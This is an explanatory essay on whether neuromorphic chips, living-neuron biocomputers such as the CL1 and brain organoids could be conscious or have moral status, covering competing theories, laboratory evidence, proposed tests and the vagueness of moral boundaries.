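The first machine is an ordinary silicon chip, whose gates are made of transistors. The second is neuromorphic. *Computing inspired by the brain* (Brown and Varghese, 2026) describes neuromorphic hardware as mimicking both the architecture and the signalling of biological neurons. Some of these chips communicate with spikes, and some use continuously varying voltages instead of ones and zeros. The third machine uses living neurons. A small group of them can serve as an AND gate if it fires strongly only when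 two pulses arrive together, and software can read strong firing as 1 and weak firing as 0.

Neurons are less reliable than transistors, so the third machine needs constant correction. If each group gives the wrong answer 1% of the time and P needs 1,000 correct steps in a row, the chance of an error-free run is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. If three groups perform every step and the majority decides, the error rate at each step falls from p = 0.01 to 3p²(1 − p) + p³, which is about 0.0003, provided their errors are independent. The chance of an error-free run rises to about 74%. With enough of this correction, all three machines give the same outputs for the same inputs.

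| Theory | Silicon | Neuromorphic chip | Neurons as logic gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computational functionalism | Conscious if P is the right program | The same | The same |
| Life and self-maintenance | Not conscious | Not conscious unless the hardware is in some sense alive | The cells are alive, but P does nothing to keep them so |
| Large-scale electrical rhythms | Not conscious | Not with present hardware | Possible only if rhythms form across the gates |
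| Biological computationalism | Very unlikely | Depends on how brain-like the design is | The cells compute in the right way, but P does not |

Functionalists can treat the machines alike because P is the same on all three. The biological theories differ most over the neuromorphic chip. A chip that imitates spikes with ordinary digital circuits is not much closer to a brain than a laptop. A chip that uses continuous voltages, and whose computation depends on the physical details of the circuit, might meet some of Milinkovic and Aru's conditions without being alive.

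The third machine has living neurons throughout and still does not clearly satisfy any of the biological theories. To make the cells run P, the engineer has to correct or ignore almost everything that distinguishes them from transistors, including their drifting responses, their chemistry and their influence on neighbouring groups. These are the features biological naturalists consider important. If each group sits in its own well, no electrical rhythm can spread from one to the next. P is also as separable from the neurons as from silicon, since the engineer could move it back to the first machine.

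*From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) argues that two systems can run the same algorithm without undergoing the same physical process. Nor do the neurons in a living computer do what a brain does just because they are made of the same material. Spectators in a stadium could serve as logic gates by raising cards according to fixed rules. Each spectator would be conscious, but nobody would conclude that the program they were running was conscious too.

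In the blog post *Artificial Biological Intelligence*, Izak Tait imagines a large language model running in living neural tissue. He predicts that people who now say AI is made of the wrong material would find a new reason to deny that this model was conscious. Some might, and they would deserve criticism for it. But Seth, Godfrey-Smith, and Milinkovic and Aru have already said they are looking for more than living cells, so they could consistently doubt that a language model built from neural logic gates was conscious.

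Present biocomputers work differently from the third machine. The CL1's software stimulates the cells and reads their spikes, but it does not make groups of neurons behave as logic gates, so the cells' chemistry and their effects on one another help determine what the device does. A machine made of neural logic gates would be the better computer, since it would run any program and give the same answer every time, but the biological theories give more reason to ask whether a CL1 is conscious.

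Because biocomputers contain living cells, the premise that consciousness requires such cells no longer rules out consciousness in every computer. This does not show that any computer is conscious, and a cell culture's success at a task adds little evidence of consciousness. *Artificial Intelligence and Metazoan Nervous Systems* considers living cultures that adapted to a task through feedback, and concludes that such work bears on questions about learning and organisation but leaves subjective experience unresolved. De Weerd points out that the parts of a device combining living tissue with software would fit together very differently from the way they do in an animal. Such a device could therefore contain everything that both functionalists and biological naturalists ask for and still not be conscious.

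## Evidence on whether neural cultures feel anything

The philosophical arguments do not settle whether any neural culture alive today feels anything. The cultures cannot report any experience, so the evidence has to come from their electrical activity and from comparisons with the brains of people who can describe what they experience.

### What laboratories have recorded

In August 2019, Trujillo and colleagues in Alysson Muotri's group reported that their human brain organoids produced coordinated waves of activity resembling those of premature babies. According to Scientific American's *Can Lab-Grown Brains Become Conscious?*, the waves continued for months before the team ended the experiment. Coordinated activity across the brain is one property of a conscious brain, so the finding led ethicists and scientists to ask whether laboratories should let organoids develop that far.

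Trujillo and colleagues trained a statistical model to estimate the age of premature babies from features of their brain recordings, then gave it recordings from organoids. Once the organoids were several months old, the model's estimates rose with their real age. But the model had learned only to estimate ages, so it would have produced an age for any recording, including one from something quite unlike a baby. The two kinds of recording also differ, because electrodes on a baby's scalp pick up the blurred activity of a whole brain, while an organoid's electrodes touch a small ball of tissue.

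The pattern in premature babies consists of quiet periods broken by strong, synchronised waves. Croxford and Bayne (2024) argue in *The Case Against Organoid Consciousness* that there is no good reason to think these waves are directly involved in consciousness. They may only prepare the brain for later development. The organoids were also highly simplified models of a single brain region. Even a perfect match would not show that they were conscious, because scientists do not know when a fetus or a premature baby becomes conscious, and they have to be at least as unsure about an organoid that resembles one.

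Paola Arlotta's laboratory at Harvard has now kept some organoids alive for five years, ten times as long as the cells in a CL1 are supposed to last. This matters because many sceptics' arguments rely on the tissue being immature. *Facing the possibility of consciousness in human brain organoids* (Wood, Wang and colleagues, 2025) puts the most advanced organoids at about the level of a fetal brain 24 weeks after conception, based on which genes are active. Longer survival gives the cells time to mature further. But a five-year-old organoid is very different from the brain of a five-year-old child, who has spent those years seeing, moving and being hungry.

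In the experiment that sounds most alarming, Sergiu Pașca's laboratory at Stanford fused four organoids into an assembloid that models the route pain signals take to the brain. The organoids represent the sensory neurons, the spinal cord, the thalamus (which relays signals to the cortex) and the cortex. The assembloid responded when the researchers applied capsaicin, the substance that makes chilli peppers burn, according to *Научат думать?*, a Russian news report from 5-tv.ru.

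The assembloid's makers say that it cannot feel pain because it only transmits the signal. The unpleasantness of pain depends on further brain circuits, which the assembloid lacks. Patients on morphine sometimes say that the pain is still there but no longer bothers them, which gives this distinction some support. However, the makers' argument would not apply to a later assembloid that included the missing circuits.

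### What the main theories require

Croxford and Bayne cite a review that counted 22 neurobiological theories of consciousness, none of which has the support of most researchers. Three approaches cover much of the range, and they lead to different conclusions about the same culture.

Integrated information theory measures consciousness by Φ (phi), the information a system generates as a unified whole. Two unconnected networks do not form a unified whole, however active each one is. The theory requires neither senses nor a body, and Wood and colleagues, drawing on *Theoretical Neurobiology of Consciousness Applied to Human Cerebral Organoids* (Owen, Huang and Duclos, 2023), say that its threshold for minimal consciousness is exceptionally low. By this standard an organoid could well be conscious, and so perhaps could the flat culture in a CL1, because its neurons influence one another in loops.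 Nobody can calculate Φ exactly for so many cells. The theory also allows for consciousness in thermostats, so someone who worries about a neuron culture on this basis alone should worry about many ordinary devices too. Φ also doesn't measure whether an experience is pleasant or unpleasant, so it could not establish sentience.

Global workspace theory is more demanding. According to the theory, information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely, so that many specialised processes can use it. A driver may not notice the hum of the engine until it changes, but can then talk about it, remember it and decide to pull over. Wood and colleagues think that organoids already show the beginnings of such broadcasting, because activity spreads spontaneously across the organoids' networks. But activity can spread widely without carrying information that anything uses, as it does in an epileptic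 seizure. A flat culture of cortical cells also has no known specialised processes to receive a broadcast. An assembloid with several regions comes closer, but to show that it had a workspace, researchers would need evidence that information in one region changes what the others do.

Other theories start from the body. According to Nautilus' *Does Consciousness Require a Body?* (2026), Antonio Damasio was among the first neuroscientists to publish research suggesting that feelings such as hunger and pain provide the foundation for consciousness. A neural culture has no stomach or skin to give rise to such feelings. Marshall Devor and Mark Baron propose that the capacity to feel comes from the brainstem, the part of the brain that joins the spinal cord. Their main evidence, according to ETV Bharat's *Could Consciousness Begin Deep In The Brain?* (2026), is that extensive damage to the cortex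 usually leaves pain intact, while damage to certain parts of the brainstem consistently causes coma. The same evidence could mean that the brainstem only keeps the cortex awake, and Devor and Baron present their idea as a hypothesis. If they are right, a CL1 feels nothing, however many neurons it has, because its cells come from the cortex or the hippocampus.

The brainstem hypothesis would also change which cultures deserve the most attention. Wood and colleagues limit their concern to organoids with several regions, and exclude those that model a single region, including the brainstem. But if brainstem circuits produce feeling, a small organoid of the right part of the brainstem could matter more than a large organoid of the cortex. Jonathan Birch and Heather Browning raise a similar possibility about the midbrain, the upper part of the brainstem, based on a theory by Bjorn Merker. Croxford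 and Bayne reply that in Merker's theory, the midbrain supports consciousness only because it combines information about the body with information about the surroundings, neither of which reaches an isolated piece of midbrain tissue.

### Croxford and Bayne's case against

Because the theories disagree, Croxford and Bayne do not choose one. They look for requirements that most theories share and argue that an organoid with no sensory input and no way of acting fails to meet them. Their first argument concerns the body:

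1. The only things known to be conscious are organisms that have a history of sensing the world and acting in it.
2. That history shapes the brain. Signals from the body and the senses strengthen some connections and remove others.
3. Without it, a brain is extremely unlikely to develop the organisation that consciousness requires.
4. An isolated organoid has no such history.
5. So an isolated organoid is not a plausible candidate for consciousness.

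One objection is that dreamers have vivid experiences while largely cut off from the world. Croxford and Bayne reply that a dreaming brain has already had years of contact with a body and its surroundings. They compare this to reading. We can imagine a creature that could read without ever having encountered text, but everyone who actually reads has had a lot of practice with words.

The first premise is weaker than it looks. Croxford and Bayne note that nobody has obtained behaviour suggesting consciousness from a disembodied brain, but that would be true even if some were conscious, because they have no means of behaving.

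The argument depends mostly on the third premise, and the evidence for it is indirect. Croxford and Bayne point to people born with cataracts in both eyes, who have permanent difficulty with fine detail and shapes if surgeons remove the cataracts after the age of ten. People who develop cataracts as adults can have them removed decades later and see normally at once. This is good evidence that early experience shapes the visual system. But the people born with cataracts do see something after surgery, and they were conscious all along. The example therefore supports the claim that a deprived brain has different or poorer experiences more strongly than the claim that it has none.

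The second argument concerns representations, which are states that stand for something, as a map stands for a town:

1. Only a system that has representations can be conscious.
2. A state is a representation only if something uses it as one.
3. An isolated organoid is very unlikely to use any of its states in this way.
4. So an isolated organoid is very unlikely to be conscious.

Croxford and Bayne illustrate the second premise with seaweed that happens to wash up in the shape of the word "dragon". The seaweed isn't a word unless someone reads it. An opponent could reply that the same kind of activity in a human brain represents something, such as a touch on the hand, so it represents the same thing in an organoid. Croxford and Bayne answer that a 3D-printed model of the brain's map of the body would have the same layout but represent nothing unless something used it. They also doubt that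 an organoid could grow an accurate map of a body it has never had.

They acknowledge that some theories, including integrated information theory, reject the first premise. They respond that these theories tend to extend consciousness so widely that they give no special reason for concern about organoids. Moods raise another doubt about the premise. A gloomy mood can feel bad without seeming to be about anything in particular, and philosophers disagree about whether such moods represent something. If they don't, the argument could rule out an organoid that sees a red tomato but not one that simply feels bad, and the second possibility matters more for moral status.

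### Islands of awareness

In an earlier paper, published in 2020, Bayne, Anil Seth and the neuroscientist Marcello Massimini asked whether there could be "islands of awareness". Croxford and Bayne explain that an island of awareness is a stream of consciousness that is not shaped by sensory input from the outside world or the body, and that cannot express itself through movement. A conscious organoid in a dish would be an example.

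Brain tissue other than organoids might also feel something when isolated. Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by disconnecting one half of the brain from the other half and from the body, leaving it in the skull with its blood supply. The patient speaks with the other half, so nobody can ask the disconnected half whether it feels anything. A brain kept going outside the body might also have feelings. In 2019 researchers at Yale pumped a blood substitute through pigs' brains, starting four hours after slaughter, and restored many functions of the cells for six hours. They saw no organised activity across the whole brain, but the fluid contained drugs that suppress the firing of neurons, so the experiment could not show whether such activity would otherwise have returned.

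These cases make islands of awareness easier to take seriously, but they are weaker evidence that organoids could be conscious. The disconnected half of a brain belonged to someone who had used it for years, and each pig's brain had been part of a living animal. Croxford and Bayne accept that a brain that loses contact with the world might remain conscious for a while, and deny only that a brain is likely to become conscious without ever having had such contact. A conscious organoid would therefore be evidence against their view, but a conscious disconnected hemisphere would not.

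### The case for taking organoids seriously

Wood and colleagues do not claim that any organoid is conscious. They object to confident denials, such as the statement that consciousness in organoids is "biologically unfounded". Their case has four main steps:

1. Researchers value organoids because they develop much as a human brain does.
2. A human brain normally becomes conscious at some point in that development.
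3. The obstacles that now limit organoids, such as the lack of blood vessels, are technical and probably temporary.
4. So people who say that organoids will not become conscious have to explain why development would stop short of it.

Organoids give some evidence that a body matters less than sceptics believe. Researchers once doubted that the processes of human brain development could occur outside an embryo, but they do occur in organoids. Even without sensory input, organoids contain cells with markers of regions that scientists associate with consciousness, such as the prefrontal cortex, although these cells are scattered and not layered as they would be in a brain. Organoids have also reached a fetal stage close to the period, between about 24 and 28 weeks, when connections form between the thalamus and the cortex. Some scientists think conscious pain depends on these connections.

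The first two steps make it hard to praise organoids as faithful models of the brain while also saying that they could never be conscious. But a model can be faithful in only some respects. Wood and colleagues compare brain organoids with heart organoids, which start to beat once they are mature enough. A cluster of heart cells can beat on its own, but it cannot circulate blood without vessels and a body. The two sides disagree about whether consciousness is more like beating or more like circulation, so the comparison cannot settle the question.

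The same problem affects the fourth step. Wood and colleagues say that organoids contain an inner capacity for consciousness and that laboratories merely remove barriers to it. On Croxford and Bayne's view, a body is one of the causes of consciousness, so its absence is more than a barrier. Shifting the burden of proof to the sceptics provides no evidence on that point. Proving that consciousness will emerge would be just as hard as proving that it won't, and Wood and colleagues admit that a mature network might be an "empty house", with everything in place except experience.

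The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Croxford and Bayne state that they have not ruled out consciousness in organoids, so Wood and colleagues' criticism of overconfidence does not apply to them. Wood and colleagues expect tissue to become a steadily stronger candidate for consciousness as it grows larger and better organised, but Croxford and Bayne doubt that this would strengthen the case much without a body or an environment.

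### Whether a game can stand in for a body

Croxford and Bayne restrict their conclusion to isolated tissue, and say there may be a strong case for caution about organoids connected to robots or computers. Their conclusion does not apply to a culture that plays Pong, because playing in a closed loop is a simple form of sensing and acting.

The game goes some way towards meeting their requirement about representations. Pulses at certain electrodes encode the ball's position. If the culture learns, cells elsewhere respond to that position in a way that helps the paddle meet the ball, so something in the dish is using the signal. This use is very modest, since a thermostat also responds to a signal in a way that suits the temperature. But if it is too little to count as a representation, the argument needs a standard for how much is enough.

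The requirement of a bodily history is harder to meet. Zhou and colleagues' cultures spend 60 days on the chip before any task begins, and by then many of their connections have formed. The Pong cultures also retained little from one short session to the next. A newborn's brain and body have already shaped each other for months. A culture that grew up in a closed loop from its first week would be a better test of whether a simulated world can shape neural development as a body does.

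Even that culture would have an environment to interact with but not much of a body. On theories like Damasio's, feelings are closely tied to the body's needs, and missing the ball in Pong does not leave the cells short of nutrients. Engineers could change this by letting a culture's activity control its own glucose supply, so that it had to respond correctly to stay alive. This would bring the culture closer to having a body than a more detailed game would, since Doom's scenery is far richer than Pong's but has no bearing on the cells' needs.

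### Whether random pulses could amount to suffering

The Pong team discouraged misses by sending the culture unpredictable pulses. Milford, Shaw and Starke (2023), in *Playing Brains*, argue that people who accept the team's own theory should worry about this. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. According to the free energy principle, a culture tends to reduce surprise, in the technical sense of input that it did not predict.
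2. Mark Solms and Karl Friston have extended the principle to consciousness. On their account, growing uncertainty feels unpleasant and shrinking uncertainty feels pleasant, at least in a sufficiently complex system.
3. Unpredictable pulses increase a culture's uncertainty.
4. So if a culture like this were complex enough to be conscious, the pulses would feel unpleasant to it.
5. If it also met the other conditions for suffering, the experiment would make it suffer.

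The other conditions come from the philosopher Thomas Metzinger. Besides being conscious, a being that suffers must have a model of itself, so that it experiences the suffering as its own. It must have preferences that can be frustrated. It must also be unable to distance itself from the bad state, which has to seem inescapably real. Milford and colleagues don't rule out a rudimentary self-model, because such models seem to help organisms adapt and the culture does adapt. They see no reason to think that the culture could distance itself from a bad experience.

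Milford and colleagues concede that the Pong experiment gives no clear evidence of suffering. They doubt the cultures were complex enough to be conscious, and worry mainly about what later versions could become.

The second step is the weakest. The free energy principle is supposed to apply to any self-organising system, including many that nobody believes can feel, so reducing surprise cannot by itself be a sign of feeling. Solms and Friston need a further criterion to separate systems that feel from those that don't, and "sufficiently complex" is too vague to settle whether a culture feels. The rest of the Pong team can accept Friston's account of learning without accepting the account of feeling he developed with Solms.

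Applying Solms's idea to a dish raises a second difficulty. In the passage that Milford and colleagues quote, he says that moving away from a "homeostatic settling point" is what feels unpleasant. This point is the balanced state that a body tries to keep, such as a normal temperature, so a person who is overheating is moving away from it. Unpredictable pulses are improbable inputs, but it is not clear that they move the culture away from any balance it needs to maintain. A burst of static on the radio is also hard to predict, and it does not threaten the listener's temperature or blood sugar.

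The step about a self-model is also weak. Adapting to feedback may be part of what self-models are for, but the adjustable memristor described by Kagan and colleagues also adapts, and it would be odd to say it has a self. The argument therefore gives little reason to think that the cultures of 2022 found missing the ball unpleasant, though it is a reason to examine this kind of feedback more closely if cultures become much more complex, particularly if meeting their needs depends on what they do.

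### Perturbing the tissue

Doctors already face a version of this problem with patients who cannot speak or move after a brain injury. Many of their tests are useless for a culture. For example, they may ask a patient to imagine something and look for the matching brain activity, but an organoid cannot follow instructions. The perturbational complexity index is more promising because it requires neither language nor working senses. To calculate it, doctors disturb the brain and measure how complicated the response is.

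1. A magnetic pulse from outside the head activates part of the cortex.
2. Electrodes record the response. A computer turns it into a grid of ones and zeros, which shows where and when there was significant activity.
3. The computer compresses the grid, much as a program shrinks a file. A repetitive grid compresses well, and a varied one does not.
4. The result is adjusted for the size of the grid and the share of ones in it.

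In symbols, PCI = c·log₂(L) / (L·H), where L is the number of entries in the grid and c is the number of distinct patterns the compression method needs to describe it. H = −p·log₂(p) − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p) corrects for the share of ones, p. A high score requires the disturbance to reach a large network whose parts respond in different ways. The index distinguishes fairly well between people who are awake and those under anaesthesia or in dreamless sleep.

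Croxford and Bayne mention that researchers have begun to adapt the method to cultures, where an electrical pulse could replace the magnetic one. Milford and colleagues expect the Pong cultures to score low because they have too few neurons. The organoids that Nadimi and colleagues stimulated might also score low, because a single burst across the whole network is easy to compress.

A high score would be harder to interpret. Researchers could set a cut-off for people because many of those they tested could report whether they had been conscious. No organoid can do that, and even human infants score differently from adults. A cut-off that works for an adult brain may be too high for tissue with a simpler kind of experience, or too low for tissue that responds in complicated ways but experiences nothing.

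### The test proposed in November 2026

The neuroscientists Lucia Melloni and Stanislas Dehaene published a more ambitious proposal in the journal *Neuron* on 11 November 2026. Weiler (2026), in *Wie man testen kann, ob Gehirn-Organoide Bewusstsein besitzen*, quotes Melloni as saying she does not believe present organoids are conscious. She thinks future ones could be, and wants tests ready before then.

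5-tv.ru explains the principle with syllables. Suppose someone keeps hearing "ba-ba-ba-ba-bu". The brain can register without conscious attention that the last syllable differs from the others. The listener eventually expects the whole sequence. If the next one is "ba-ba-ba-ba-ba", the listener notices that something is wrong, even though every syllable is the same. To react to this change, a brain has to track the larger pattern as well as the latest sound.

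Doctors have used similar sequences to look for consciousness in patients with severe brain injuries. Croxford and Bayne wrote in 2024 that isolated organoids could not take such a test because they cannot process sounds. Melloni and Dehaene instead propose eight tests of differing difficulty that use electrical pulses. Researchers would repeat a pattern of pulses, change it, and record whether the tissue responds. A response to the absence of an expected pulse would be particularly interesting, because there is no new stimulus at that moment to cause it. Success in several tests would be a reason to investigate the organoid further, but it would not prove that the organoid was conscious.

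The tests will need good controls. A network driven by regular pulses might produce activity at the next expected moment simply because it had settled into a rhythm. Organoids can also tire, as those of Nadimi and colleagues did, and a changed pattern might get a stronger response just because it used less tired cells. Researchers could check for this by swapping the familiar and unfamiliar patterns, so that each serves as the surprise in half of the trials.

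### Whether such tests measure experience at all

Even a well-controlled test might measure the wrong thing. Vincent Taschereau-Dumouchel, Hakwan Lau and two colleagues argued in *Neuron* in 2026 that many supposed markers of consciousness track a general capacity to process information. Neuroscience News' *Can Neuroscience Measure True AI Consciousness?* describes one of their examples, visual masking, in which a second image prevents people from seeing the first. The mask also disrupts the brain's processing of the first image, so a scientist who compares seen and unseen images may mistake a sign of better processing for a sign of consciousness.

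A serious problem for the sequence tests is that a few lines of ordinary computer code can store a pattern, detect when it changes and flag a missing signal, and nobody would call the code conscious for that reason. Melloni and Dehaene could reply that the same ability is stronger evidence of consciousness in brain tissue, because in people it may involve conscious perception. But that reply assumes that an organoid does the task the way a person does, which its success would not show. Researchers would also have to look at how the activity spreads through the tissue.

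Lau and his colleagues recommend studying conditions in which the brain processes information without the usual experience, as in blindsight. Comparing blindsight with ordinary sight could help isolate what experience adds. This is a better way to find a marker of experience, but it still depends on patients who can say what they see. Applying the marker to an organoid would raise the same difficulty as the perturbation index, because nobody knows whether a marker that works in people also indicates experience in cultured tissue.

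A negative result would be hard to interpret too, especially for pain. A person too confused to notice a change in a pattern of syllables may still be in pain. If Devor and Baron are right about the brainstem, an organoid containing the relevant circuits could fail all eight tests and still be able to feel something unpleasant.

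## Whether the moral boundary is vague, graded or unknown, and where a turning point would lie

Even good tests may leave people unsure whether a neural culture feels anything. The moral boundary may then seem blurred, which could mean three things. Moral status may have no exact starting point, just as there is no exact second when dusk becomes night. It may come in degrees, so that some beings have more of it than others. Or it may start at an exact point that nobody can find.

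### Adding one neuron at a time

Suppose a laboratory puts a single mouse neuron in a dish and then adds more, one by one, each with its connections, following the layout of a mouse's brain. It also adds blood vessels, sense organs and a body along the way. After about 70 million steps it has a living mouse. Almost everyone would agree that the single neuron feels nothing and that the mouse can suffer. Assume for now that sentience is what gives a thing moral status.

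If the boundary is vague, some cultures in the middle are borderline cases. Someone could know everything about culture number 20 million and still be unable to say whether it is sentient, because there is no answer to find. People would have to choose how to treat it. Many road laws similarly require headlights from half an hour after sunset, which is a sensible rule even though night has no exact beginning.

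If moral status is graded, culture 20 million might matter a little and culture 60 million a good deal more, and people would have to work out how much weight to give each. Graded status need not be vague. Debts of $10 and $10,000 differ in size, but both are exact amounts and each began on a particular day.

If the boundary is sharp but unknown, one culture in a series, perhaps number 23,481,906, is the first that can feel, and the one before it feels nothing. Julius Caesar had either an even or an odd number of hairs when he died, and nobody will ever know which. Similarly, a laboratory could wrong a culture without anyone being able to find out. That possibility is a reason for caution, which would make less sense if there were no fact about whether the culture can feel.

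The moral boundary can be vague, graded and unknown at once. A culture might begin to feel at an unknown point, after a short period in which it is vague whether it feels anything, and its moral status might then increase as its experiences became richer.

### Why the series does not prove that there is no boundary

Because each step is so small, the series can seem to show that no real boundary exists. The reasoning has the form of an ancient puzzle about heaps of sand:

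1. A single neuron in a dish is not a moral patient.
2. Adding one neuron never turns something that is not a moral patient into one.
3. So nothing in the series is a moral patient, including the mouse.

If a single neuron is not a moral patient, and adding one neuron never changes that, then a mouse is not a moral patient either. That conclusion is false if mice can suffer. The argument also works backwards. If a mouse is a moral patient, and removing one neuron never changes that, then a single neuron is a moral patient too. Both versions assume that one neuron never makes a difference, yet they reach opposite conclusions, so the assumption must be wrong somewhere. Philosophers disagree about how this kind of assumption fails in vague cases, but hardly any conclude that the two ends of such a series are alike.

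Small steps do not show that the change is gradual. For example, suppose pairs of dots are linked at random in a very large set, with an average of c links per dot. As long as c is below 1, even the largest connected cluster contains only a tiny share of the dots. When c rises above 1, a giant cluster appears, and its share S of all the dots is the positive solution of S = 1 − e^(−cS). It contains about 18% of the dots at c = 1.1 and about 58% at c = 1.5. Each link is just like the others, yet the network changes quickly from scattered fragments to mostly connected.

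This example only shows that a series of equal steps can contain an abrupt change. It is not a theory of consciousness, and neurons in a brain have far more connections than these dots. With a limited number of dots, the change takes more than one link, so for a short stretch it would still be unclear whether the giant cluster had formed.

The order of construction matters too. The laboratory could build the mouse's cortex first or its brainstem first. If sentience depends on particular circuits, it would begin at a different neuron count in each case. Each series could then have an exact boundary, even though no single neuron count marks the start of sentience in both.

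### Degrees of moral status

The way people treat animals suggests that moral status comes in degrees. Killing a person seems much worse than killing a mouse, and researchers do things to mice that would be unacceptable to do to people. Kreitmair notes in *Consciousness and the Ethics of Human Brain Organoid Research* that people often explain the difference by pointing to abilities that a person has and a mouse lacks, such as reasoning, self-awareness and planning for the future.

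Degrees of moral status could rise in steps or along a smooth scale. *A Framework for Grounding the Moral Status of Intelligent Machines* (Scheessele, 2018) describes a drawback of each, following the philosophers Agnieszka Jaworska and Julie Tannenbaum. With steps, a being that has the required ability but uses it badly ranks above one that lacks it but uses a similar ability well. On a smooth scale, harming a clever person could be worse than harming a less clever one, which few people would accept.

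Scheessele holds that moral status rises in steps. Something with a good of its own, such as an oak tree, has a little, a sentient being has more, and a moral agent has full status. He counts a computer joined to living neural tissue as a machine, and gives some present machines about the same status as plants. A CL1 would rise above that level only if it were sentient.

We can explain why killing a person is worse than killing a mouse without appealing to degrees of moral status. Scheessele points out that Peter Singer, a utilitarian philosopher, insists on equal consideration and would not agree that moral agents automatically rank above animals. On a view like Singer's, equal pains count equally, but a person usually loses more by dying. The two explanations hardly differ over a neural culture that could feel only slight discomfort, since little would be at stake, but they could differ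 over one in agony. Someone who ranks beings by their reasoning might give the culture's agony less weight than a person's. Equal consideration is more convincing here, because pain doesn't hurt less when the being that feels it is bad at reasoning.

### Kreitmair's argument about degrees of consciousness

It would be convenient if degrees of moral status matched degrees of consciousness. Researchers could then use the perturbational complexity index, which measures how complicated the brain's response to a pulse is, to decide how to treat an organoid. Kreitmair calls this a "neat picture". It goes roughly like this:

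1. Consciousness has levels, from coma at the bottom to full wakefulness at the top.
2. The higher a thing's level of consciousness, the more moral status it has on that account.
3. The more moral status it has, the more protection it should get in research.
4. The index measures the level of consciousness.
5. So an organoid's score on the index shows how much protection it should get.

Patients' scores seem to fit. In a study that Kreitmair cites, patients in a vegetative state scored below 0.31. Those who were minimally conscious or just emerging from that state scored between 0.32 and 0.49. Patients with locked-in syndrome, who are conscious but almost completely paralysed, scored between 0.51 and 0.62.

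Kreitmair denies that consciousness comes in degrees. One experience can be brighter or more varied than another, but either there is something it is like to be in a state or there is not. A sighted person may be conscious of more things than a blind person without being more conscious.

Kreitmair thinks moral status depends on what a being's experiences contain. She holds that the death of a creature capable of a thousand different experiences would be a greater loss than the death of one that can experience only light or dark, even if both are conscious and neither shows any behaviour. A single score cannot show what an organoid's experiences contain, and she doubts that other brain measures will provide enough detail. Researchers will therefore need another way to decide how much protection to give organoids, which she thinks will probably include judging how much risk of error is acceptable.

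Her objection to the neat picture holds even if waking up is a gradual increase in consciousness. A drowsy patient in severe pain needs help more urgently than a wide-awake patient who is comfortable, regardless of their scores.

Her alternative is less convincing. The creature with a thousand experiences, all of them neutral colours, has far more kinds of experience than a creature whose only experience is agony, but most people would help the second first. Kreitmair questions whether feelings with valence deserve special weight, because a feeling that is bad for us might not be bad for a being with no sense of time. But few patients would agree to replace their anaesthetic with a drug that left every moment of an operation fully painful and only stopped them from connecting one moment with the next.

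If consciousness is all-or-nothing, as she claims, the series of cultures seems to need a first conscious member, and so a sharp boundary. But something can be all-or-nothing in ordinary cases and still have a vague beginning. A woman is either pregnant or not, yet pregnancy begins with a process that takes days, and no one second of it is obviously the start. On the other hand, a borderline feeling is hard to imagine, since even the faintest ache is still a feeling.

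Vagueness is therefore possible, but for now ignorance is the bigger problem. Scientists disagree about whether cortical tissue can feel anything by itself, whether a brainstem is enough, and whether feeling requires a body. These disagreements affect most of the cases between a single neuron and a mouse, while any vagueness would probably affect far fewer.

### Three turning points

People who ask when engineered living systems will reach a turning point could mean any of three events:

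- The first such system with moral status comes into existence.
- The first one appears whose chance of having moral status is high enough to justify precautions.
- Society treats one as a moral patient for the first time.

Whether the first event ("status" in the table) has happened depends on what the systems are like. The second ("precautions") also depends on the evidence about them, and the third ("recognition") on people's attitudes. The three events could happen in any order.

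| Order | How it could happen |
|---|---|
| Status, precautions, recognition | An organoid feels pain and nobody notices. Researchers find evidence years later, and the public eventually accepts it. |
| Status, recognition, precautions | An organoid feels pain. People come to care about it because a game gives it a face, and good evidence arrives last. |
| Precautions, status, recognition | Researchers have good reason to protect an assembloid that in fact feels nothing. A later one does feel, and the public then takes notice. |
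| Precautions, recognition, status | The protection convinces the public that the assembloid can feel. The first one that really can comes later. |
| Recognition, status, precautions | Owners grow attached to an unfeeling culture that "talks" through software. A different culture begins to feel, and evidence follows. |
| Recognition, precautions, status | Owners grow attached to the talking culture. A more advanced one gives real cause for concern, and only its successor can feel. |

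One or more of these events may never happen. Rules are best aimed at the second, because nobody can observe the first directly and the third can rest on a mistake. New evidence can't change whether a culture suffered last year, but it can move the second turning point. If scientists refuted the theory that had caused concern about an assembloid, the reason for protecting it would disappear.

A good trigger for precautions should have some connection with sentience, and researchers should be able to check for it.

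### Neuron number

Counting neurons is the easiest check, and companies like to quote the number. IO+ compares the 16 million neurons in the Singapore rack to a frog's brain. But counts vary with the method and the source. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) reconstructs the neurons of one female fruit fly from microscope images, while *The number of neurons in Drosophila and mosquito brains* (Raji and Potter, 2021) uses a method that breaks up the tissue and counts the cell nuclei. For honeybees, *Arthropod spatial cognition* and *The Bee as a Model to Investigate Brain and Behavioural Asymmetries* give different figures. Figures for the CL1 differ even more. Particle.news' summary, *Cortical Labs Pilots Wetware Data Centers and Opens Cloud Access*, gives a quarter of the number in IO+.

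| | Neurons | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly | 139,255 | Dorkenwald and colleagues |
| Fruit fly | about 199,000 | Raji and Potter |
| CL1 | about 200,000 | Particle.news |
| CL1 | about 800,000 | IO+ |
| Honeybee worker | about 810,000 | *Arthropod spatial cognition* |
| Honeybee | 960,000 | *The Bee as a Model to Investigate Brain and Behavioural Asymmetries* |

So a CL1 has roughly as many neurons as a fruit fly or more, and on the higher count nearly as many as a honeybee. Anyone who thinks a bee might be sentient cannot dismiss a CL1 just because it is small. Birch (2024), in *When is a brain organoid a sentience candidate?*, makes this point about organoids, some of which already have about as many neurons as a bee. Researchers hope to make others with around 10 million neurons.

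But a similar neuron count is not evidence that the CL1 can feel. The fly's neurons belong to more than 8,400 cell types and have 54.5 million connections, or about 390 per neuron. Dorkenwald and colleagues traced routes from light-sensitive cells to the neurons that carry commands towards the body. In the honeybee, about 430,000 neurons are in the parts of the brain that process vision. The CL1's neurons are not connected to eyes or a body.

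The human brain shows even more clearly that neuron count is a poor guide to consciousness. Birch points out that the cerebellum, a region at the back that helps control movement, has about 69 billion neurons, while the cortex has 16 billion. Someone who looked for consciousness by counting neurons would choose the cerebellum. Yet there is strong evidence that it does not produce conscious experience, and a person born without one can have trouble with movement but otherwise develop normal mental abilities.

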